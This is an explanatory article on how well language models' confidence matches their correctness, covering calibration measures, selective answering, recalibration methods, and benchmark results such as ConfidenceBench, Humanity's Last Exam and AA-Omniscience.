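# How well language model confidence tracks correctness, and why dropout variance misses consistent errors

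## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and it rains on about seventy of them, the service is well calibrated. The same test works on a large language model, where confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a given answer is correct. For example, we can collect all the answers with a confidence of 0.8 and check whether about 80% of them are right.

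One way to get such a number is to ask the model how sure it is. Another is to run the model many times with some random disturbance and see how much the answers vary. A well-known version of this is Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed it in 2016 as a measure of a network's uncertainty.

Whether any of these numbers can be treated as a probability has to be tested empirically, and accuracy scores don't test it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

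### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network, ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next pass, a loop that Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. It can always take the most probable token, in which case the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Or it can sample, that is, draw at random, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

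A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the top token has probability 0.67 at $T = 1$, 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.51 at $T = 2$. The order of the tokens is the same at all three temperatures.

### Four sources of confidence

The token probabilities are the most direct source. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

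$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying the token probabilities of a two-token answer, 0.9 and 0.8, gives 0.72. Longer answers score lower whether or not they are right, because they have more factors below 1, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens (0.85 here). A harder problem is that these probabilities apply to wordings rather than to claims. "Paris" and "It is Paris" make the same claim but split the probability between them. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*.

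Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is the number a model writes when someone asks how confident it is. Obtaining it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only indication of confidence that ordinary users see, apart from hedges such as "probably". But the model generates "90%" token by token, just as it generates the answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the number is sensitive to how the request is phrased.

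Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from how often its sampled answers agree, without asking the model to report it. If the model answers the same question ten times at a temperature above zero and eight of the answers agree, its estimated confidence is 0.8. The estimate is coarse because with five samples, for example, it can only change in steps of 0.2. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a ranking measure partly for this reason. Researchers must also decide which answers count as the same, and a measure called semantic entropy groups them by meaning.

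Variation under dropout comes from randomness inside the network instead of in the choice of words. It is measured as a spread rather than a probability, so a dropout variance of 0.02 does not mean that the answer is 98% likely to be right. One can test directly whether high-variance answers are wrong more often than low-variance ones, but measuring calibration requires first converting the variance into a confidence.

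A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Any result about "model confidence" therefore applies only to the method used to extract that confidence.

### Calibration, discrimination and three measures

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence as perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, the answers with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. Discrimination is a separate quality that measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. A score that gives 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is miscalibrated at both values.

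The usual measures all use two inputs for each of $N$ answers: a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Since few answers share exactly the same confidence, one sorts them into $M$ bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the share of right answers in each bin with the average confidence there:

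$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Large bins count for more. Zero is the best value.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected Brier score for a confidence of $c$ is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when $c = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

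AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it works as well on dropout variance (with the sign flipped) as on a percentage.

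### One hundred answers from two models

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.7 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.4 on the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |

Model A has an ECE of 0, since its confidence equals its accuracy. Model B is a little underconfident on its high-confidence answers (0.95 accuracy against 0.9 confidence) and overconfident on its low-confidence ones (0.325 accuracy against 0.4 confidence), so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06.

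AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs. Another 522 pairs are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100 = 0.857. Every pair in Model A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The treatment of ties matters in practice because stated confidences tend to be round numbers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Read literally, it would give Model A an AUROC of 0 and Model B 0.73.

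Model B is more useful than Model A, although its ECE is worse, because a reader knows which 60 of its answers to rely on and which 40 to check. With Model A, the reader knows only that 30 of the 100 answers are wrong, but not which ones. Any model that, like Model A, gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points this out and therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE.

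### What goes into a Brier score

The Brier score did put the two models in the right order, and an old result from weather forecasting explains why. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Siegert (2013) sets them out in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* as

$$\text{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Group the answers by confidence. Let group $g$ hold a share $w_g$ of them, with confidence $c_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then:

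- Reliability is $\sum_g w_g (c_g - a_g)^2$, the calibration error in squared form.
- Resolution is $\sum_g w_g (a_g - a)^2$, which grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right.
- Uncertainty is $a(1-a)$, which depends on accuracy alone.

Both models have an uncertainty term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A's miscalibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.21. Model B's miscalibration adds 0.004 and its resolution subtracts 0.094, which gives a score of 0.12. Model B scores better because it separates right answers from wrong ones, even though it is slightly less calibrated, so a low Brier score does not prove good calibration.

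A low Brier score can also simply reflect easy questions. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than Model B, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between models of different accuracy unless their components are reported too.

Variation in confidence does not by itself improve a forecaster's score. Siegert constructs a forecaster whose probabilities follow the true ones except in one case out of six, where it forecasts certainty for an event with a 55% chance. Its reliability term (0.034) exceeds its resolution (0.029), so it scores slightly worse than a forecaster that always gives the long-run average. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution also ignores direction, so a score that gives 1 to every wrong answer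 and 0 to every right one has the highest possible resolution. The reliability term, which is then 1, penalizes such a score.

### How far ECE depends on the bins

Computing Model B's ECE with a single bin from 0 to 1 lowers it from 0.06 to zero. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average confidence, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, equals the accuracy of 0.70. Finer bins prevent this, but each one holds few answers, so its accuracy can differ from its confidence by chance. Out of ten answers with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.7, exactly seven are correct only about 27% of the time. Because the formula takes absolute values, it counts every chance deviation as error, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples.

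There is no standard way to choose the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten, and repeats the calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of answers to check whether the result holds. Because ECE depends on the bins, a difference of a point or two between papers may not reflect a difference in calibration.

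Cancellation also happens between groups of questions, and finer bins cannot fix it there. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, where two versions of a model have accuracies of 50% and 70% but both always have 60% confidence. ECE is 0 on the pooled answers but 0.1 on each version separately. The same thing happens in real data. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one multilingual model has an ECE of 0.045 over its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on the items about dates and times. Small-sample bias accounts for part of that gap, but hardly most of it.

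### Answering only when confidence is high

Selective prediction puts discrimination to work. The system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and withholds the answer otherwise. Two numbers describe the result, here in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where $C$ and $E$ count the right and wrong answers that the system releases:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{Risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

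With a threshold of 0.5, Model B releases 60 answers, 3 of them wrong, for a coverage of 0.6 and a risk of 5%. Model A can release either all its answers, at a risk of 30%, or none. To release only 60, it would have to choose them at random, which would leave the risk at about 30%.

Another way to compare the models is to score a right answer $1-\tau$, a wrong answer $-\tau$, and an abstention zero. At $\tau = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains. Model B scores 0.09 per question by answering only its 60 strong ones. Model A would score $-0.10$ per question by answering everything, so it does best by never answering. Its calibration is good enough to show that it should abstain, since its confidence of 0.7 is below 0.8, but doesn't help it score above zero.

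The gains on real tasks can be large. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions from ARC-Challenge, applying the threshold to either the model's average token log-probability or a score from a second step in which the model checked its own answer. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.369 with log-probability and 0.271 with the self-check score. With the error rate held to 10%, the self-check score raised coverage from under 1% of the questions to 46%. The improvement at 80% coverage was smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the error rate fell from 0.444 to 0.395.

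### Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the network as it is and adjusts its confidence afterwards. Someone takes a set of questions with known answers, kept apart from the training data, and fits a function that maps the original confidence to a better one. Three methods are common:

- Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and replaces the logit $z$ of a yes-or-no prediction with the probability $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$.
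- Temperature scaling fits one number. It divides all the logits by $T$ before the softmax, the same operation as in sampling, but here the aim is to make the top probability match the accuracy.
- Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It fits a staircase that never goes down, placing the steps so as to minimize squared error.

Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single positive number, reduced the ECE to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Temperature scaling did not affect accuracy because it cannot change which logit is largest.

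These adjustments do little for discrimination. A strictly increasing function keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC is unchanged and the system releases the same answers at any given coverage. For Model B, moving 0.9 up to 0.95 and 0.4 down to 0.325 reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score from 0.120 to 0.116, but AUROC remains 0.857. No function can improve Model A's discrimination, because its 100 confidences are identical and would all be given the same new value.

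Recalibration is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only if the function applied to the scores is strictly increasing. Isotonic regression has flat steps that give the same score to answers that used to have different ones, which can shift AUROC a little. Histogram binning gives far more answers the same score because it replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) finds that it lowers AUROC.

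Temperature scaling is strictly increasing when applied to a single confidence or to a choice between two options, so it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. With more options it can change that order, because its effect on the top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two images. The first image has a top probability of 0.45 and another option at 0.40, while the second has a top probability of 0.40 and three other options at 0.20 each. At a temperature of 0.3, the top probabilities become 0.59 and 0.77, so the second image now has the higher confidence.

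This reordering seems to achieve little. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tried temperature scaling on three image networks. Calibration improved each time, but the confidence ranking got hardly any closer to the ideal, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed that gap the most. The average adds new information about each input, which rescaling an existing score cannot do.

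### Missing knowledge and inherently uncertain questions

A model can have a confidence of 0.5 for different reasons. The uncertainty may be inherent in the question, as with a fair coin toss, which nobody can call with more than 50% confidence. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not reduce it. The model may instead lack knowledge, for example because it saw too little about a battle in training to be sure of the year. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

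Shorinwa and colleagues give examples of uncertainty inherent in the question and uncertainty that comes from the model. Tomorrow's temperature is inherently uncertain. The seventh decimal of the square root of 2 is always 5, so when GPT-4o mini answered 6, the error came from the model. Many questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a vague question has several acceptable answers, and the model may lack the information needed for some of them.

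ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't distinguish inherent uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, because they are calculated only from confidence and outcomes. The distinction matters when deciding what to do next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend withholding the answer when the uncertainty is inherent, and looking up information or training further when it is epistemic.

Missing knowledge also doesn't always lower a model's confidence. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) imagines a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It gives very high confidence to "dog" and very low confidence to "cat", and it gets many cats wrong. More pictures of cats would fix this, so the uncertainty is epistemic by definition, but a user can't tell from a confident "dog" that the training data included only one picture of a cat.

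## Frontier models asked to state a probability

Companies that sell access to their strongest models often withhold the token probabilities, but anyone can ask such a model to state the probability that its answer is correct. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ConfidenceBench, a test of these stated probabilities, with results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

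### How ConfidenceBench works

The test has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first author wrote them all by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in anyone's training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning.** Someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
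- **High-precision mathematics.** Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to a whole number. The answer is 85, but anyone who first rounds √867 to 29.445 picks up a 5 instead of a 4 and gets 107.
- **Word lookup.** Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*?
- **Unknowable.** What color was the kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on April 1, 2026?

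Each question ends with instructions to give an answer letter and the probability that it is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The instructions define 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Every model answered all the questions three times at a temperature of 1. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

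When a model refused, or its reply contained no readable answer, the researchers entered a random option at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refuse hard questions. But most refusals came on word lookup, and most of those were about copyright, so a model that declines to quote Harry Potter gets the same score as one that doesn't know the word. This matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 18.7% of the time.

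The table shows the leaders, GPT-5 at its three settings of reasoning effort, and the five models with the worst Brier scores. The last row shows a hypothetical guesser who picks an option at random and always states a probability of 25%.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
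| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| Random guesser | 0.250 | 0.1875 | 0 |

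### Five models below the random guesser

Five of the 15 models have a worse Brier score than the guesser, but the comparison favors the guesser. The Brier score's uncertainty term is largest when half the answers are right, so it is 0.1875 for the guesser and 0.220 for Claude Opus 4.1, even though Claude Opus 4.1 is right far more often.

A fairer baseline for each model is a forecaster that has the same accuracy and always states that accuracy as its confidence. Opus 4.1 scores better than this baseline (0.191 against 0.220), and so does Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227 against 0.239). The confidence these two models stated therefore carried some information about which answers were correct, even though both scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly ties with its baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores slightly worse than its own.

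Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, at 0.367 against 0.247. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. It was one of Google's newer models at the time, but it did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

### Is the most accurate model the best calibrated?

The main claim of ffrench-Constant and colleagues is that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated. They base the calibration ranking on Brier scores, which round to 0.103 for both models. Opus's lead before rounding is small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini. Even a clear lead would not show that Opus is better calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination.

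Other figures in the paper support the claim better. Opus has a slightly lower ECE than Gemini, though GPT-5 at standard effort has a lower ECE than either. The gap between Opus (0.059) and Gemini (0.115) is wider with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

The comparison with a constant forecaster supports the same conclusion. Opus's Brier score is better than its constant forecaster's by 0.079, and Gemini's by only 0.040. Gemini's good score therefore comes more from answering more questions correctly, while Opus's comes more from its confidence. The claim is probably true of these 200 questions, although the tied Brier scores are poor evidence for it.

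The study also concludes that more reasoning and larger models improve calibration. Its cleanest comparison is between the three GPT-5 settings, which use the same underlying model. Going from low to standard effort improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but high effort was slightly worse than standard, and ECE barely changed. Larger models usually scored better than smaller ones in the same family, but GPT-5 at low effort had a worse Brier score than GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133).

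The change between two versions of Claude Opus is more convincing. From version 4.5 to 4.6, ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.069 and the Brier score from 0.149 to 0.103. Accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 76.0%, which can explain very little of those improvements.

### Results by category

Almost every model did well on mathematics, in both accuracy and calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the exception, and it was also severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

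On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% but were right considerably more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this category the main source of miscalibration. The test itself may cause part of the effect. Its prompt defines 25 as the number for a random guess, so a model that gives 25 may simply be following instructions. If models beat chance on these questions, general knowledge must help with some of them (kiosks in a given city may tend to be one color), so those questions are not quite unknowable.

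### What 200 questions and one volunteer can settle

The standard deviations in the paper measure how much a model's score changed between runs on the same questions. They don't include the variation that would come from using a different set of questions. With 200 questions, that variation gives an accuracy of 76% a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and could give a Brier score of 0.103 a standard error of up to 0.02. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this noise. The gap between Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.367 is clear, but the order of the top half-dozen models remains doubtful.

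The human score deserves even less weight. Two models reportedly beat the volunteer, but the margin is 0.002 and another volunteer could easily have scored differently. The volunteer's figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy was 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, that averages 66%, not the reported 70.5%.

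### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

A larger study suggests that the choice of questions matters as much as the choice of model. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, after preregistering their analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but underconfident on easy science trivia. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

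The LifeEval task varies only in difficulty, whereas sets of questions differ in other ways too. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. Predicting within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, and predicting within 1 year is nearly hopeless for a newborn. With the 1-year margin, models gave an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%.

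Models sold as reasoning models stated confidence that matched their accuracy much more closely than ordinary chat models did. On average, their predictions had a 54.2% chance of being within the margin, and their mean confidence was 53.5%. The chat models' predictions were about as good, at 52.8%, but their mean confidence was 66.5%. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, gave almost the same confidence, around 80%, however hard the question was.

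Michael and colleagues favor the simplest explanation, which is statistical. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, accuracy falls faster than confidence on hard questions and rises faster on easy ones, even if models have no special tendency to overstate their confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports compatible results from 12 models, all of which had a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy on hard tasks than on standard ones. The gap rose from −0.025 to 0.196 for the Claude model and from 0.108 to 0.372 for the GPT model. A model therefore has no single level of overconfidence that applies across tests.

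### Newer models on two leaderboards

Developers' own reports seldom give calibration figures, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found. Two public leaderboards come closer, though they measure different things.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The tested model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model compares the answer with the official one. The leaderboard reports a calibration error similar to ECE, but it takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. The most accurate model on the leaderboard answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 20%, and the third answers 46.4% correctly with an error of 51%.

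These calibration errors are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, about 54% at the third model's accuracy. The third model did hardly better than such a model, while the second did far better. A model can therefore lower its calibration error just by getting more answers right. When the test came out, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%, and some of the improvement since then must have come from higher accuracy. Accuracy also affects a safety ranking described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, because the ranking averages six tests, one of which measures miscalibration on this exam.

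The exam also tends to select questions on which models are confidently wrong, because its organizers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance when it was multiple choice. Some official answers may be wrong too, and a model that is confident and right on such a question counts as overconfident. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this.

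The other leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), tests factual recall without asking for probabilities. The model either answers or declines. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining does neither, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The score therefore reflects how much a model can recall and how well it chooses between answering and declining around that one threshold. It doesn't distinguish 60% confidence from 99%, because the model should answer in both cases.

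Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't prove that it knows much.

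Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0, and the current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. But a newer model can get more questions right without becoming more cautious. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

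The two leading models on ConfidenceBench show how much the method matters. The table compares their scores there with their February 2026 results on the exam and with the figures Artificial Analysis published for them in early 2026 on an earlier version of the Omniscience test.

| Test | What the model gives | Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidenceBench | An option and a probability | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.103 | 0.103 |
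| Humanity's Last Exam | An answer and a confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | 50% | 46% |
| AA-Omniscience | An answer or a refusal | Right minus wrong (higher is better) | 33 | 14 |

The models tie on the first test, Opus is slightly ahead on the second and Gemini is far ahead on the third. On the exam, the two models' errors differ only slightly, but Gemini's is only 4 points below what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty. Opus answered fewer questions correctly, and its error is almost 20 points below the same baseline calculated for its own answers.

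### A flat confidence that ranked first

Model A from the previous section, whose constant confidence gave it an ECE of zero, has a real counterpart. In a small 2026 benchmark on bird classification, six OpenAI and Anthropic models gave low, middle and high estimates for the sizes of bird genera, families and orders. Bird experts regularly revise these groupings, so a model should know something about them but not be completely certain.

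GPT-4o was the best calibrated of the six models by ECE. Its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied from question to question, and they happened to be about equal. Its confidence therefore gave readers almost no help in deciding which estimates to trust. GPT-4o also sometimes gave a genus the same size as the larger family that contains it, which Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not do.

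Using many different confidence values doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct values than Sonnet 5 and was worse calibrated. With only 54 questions per model, the benchmark is too small to rank the stronger models, but the GPT-4o result doesn't depend on a precise ranking. It shows that a model can rank first in practice because of the weakness of ECE.

### Betting against a stated probability

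A stated probability is more useful if the model also acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this with bets in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025). They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all newer than the models' training data, and obtained a probability for each from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They obtained these probabilities by asking for a number and by reading the token probabilities. Then they gave each model the market's probability and a limited amount of money, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

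Suppose a model states a 60% chance that something will happen and the market price implies 40%. "Yes" is then cheap by the model's own estimate. If the goal is to maximize expected money, the model should put everything on "yes". If the goal is to maximize the expected logarithm of its money, which penalizes heavy losses, the best stake is a fraction of the total:

$$f = \frac{p - m}{1 - m}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $m$ the market's. Here that is 0.2/0.6, or a third. Either way, a bet on "no" contradicts the stated 60%.

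Across all the set-ups, each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favored, and the GPT models bet on the other side in a majority of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' stakes were further from the best stake, on average, than a stake of zero would have been.

Some innocent explanations for the mismatches don't work well. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. The bets weren't random either, because each model chose the same side under both goals about 85–90% of the time. A model might reasonably move its estimate toward the market price after seeing it, but a model that moved from 60% to 50% should still bet "yes" at a price of 40%. Noise could explain some mismatches where the model's estimate was close to the market price, but hardly a majority of all mismatches.

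Pal and colleagues report that better-calibrated models tended to bet against their beliefs more often, but their data show no reliable link between calibration and consistent betting. The tendency appeared only when confidence was taken from token probabilities, where the rank correlations between the two were −0.46 and −0.25 for the two goals. For stated confidence, the correlations were slightly positive, at 0.25 and 0.11. With seven models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.79 to pass the usual test of significance, so good calibration on a set of questions is not evidence that a model will bet in line with its confidence.

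In another experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it backed down. A consistent model would defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. GPT-4o mostly did so, scoring 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1 when confidence was measured by token probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 overall and −0.17 on graduate-level science questions, where it was somewhat more likely to abandon the answers it was surer of. Most models became more consistent when the prompt required them to state their confidence.

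## How training changes the confidence a model reports

A language model's token probabilities are often well calibrated after pretraining, the first of two main training stages, but the second stage, post-training, often makes their calibration worse. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

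### Early work, 2022–2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

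Most questions don't come with answer options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues used a method called P(True). The model first answers the question at a temperature of 1. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This is a token probability, not a number the model states, but it measures confidence in the claim rather than in its wording.

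The team tried P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems, the last words of passages, and short programs. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. On the short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

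Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. The training target was the share of right answers among 30 sampled answers to each question. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on the passage-completion task. Training on several kinds of task raised the passage-completion AUROC to 0.853. The ability was therefore partly specific to the kind of question, and later experiments found the same limit.

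OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed the effect of post-training by plotting the model's probabilities for answer options A to D against how often each option was right. The probabilities matched those frequencies closely before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two plots.

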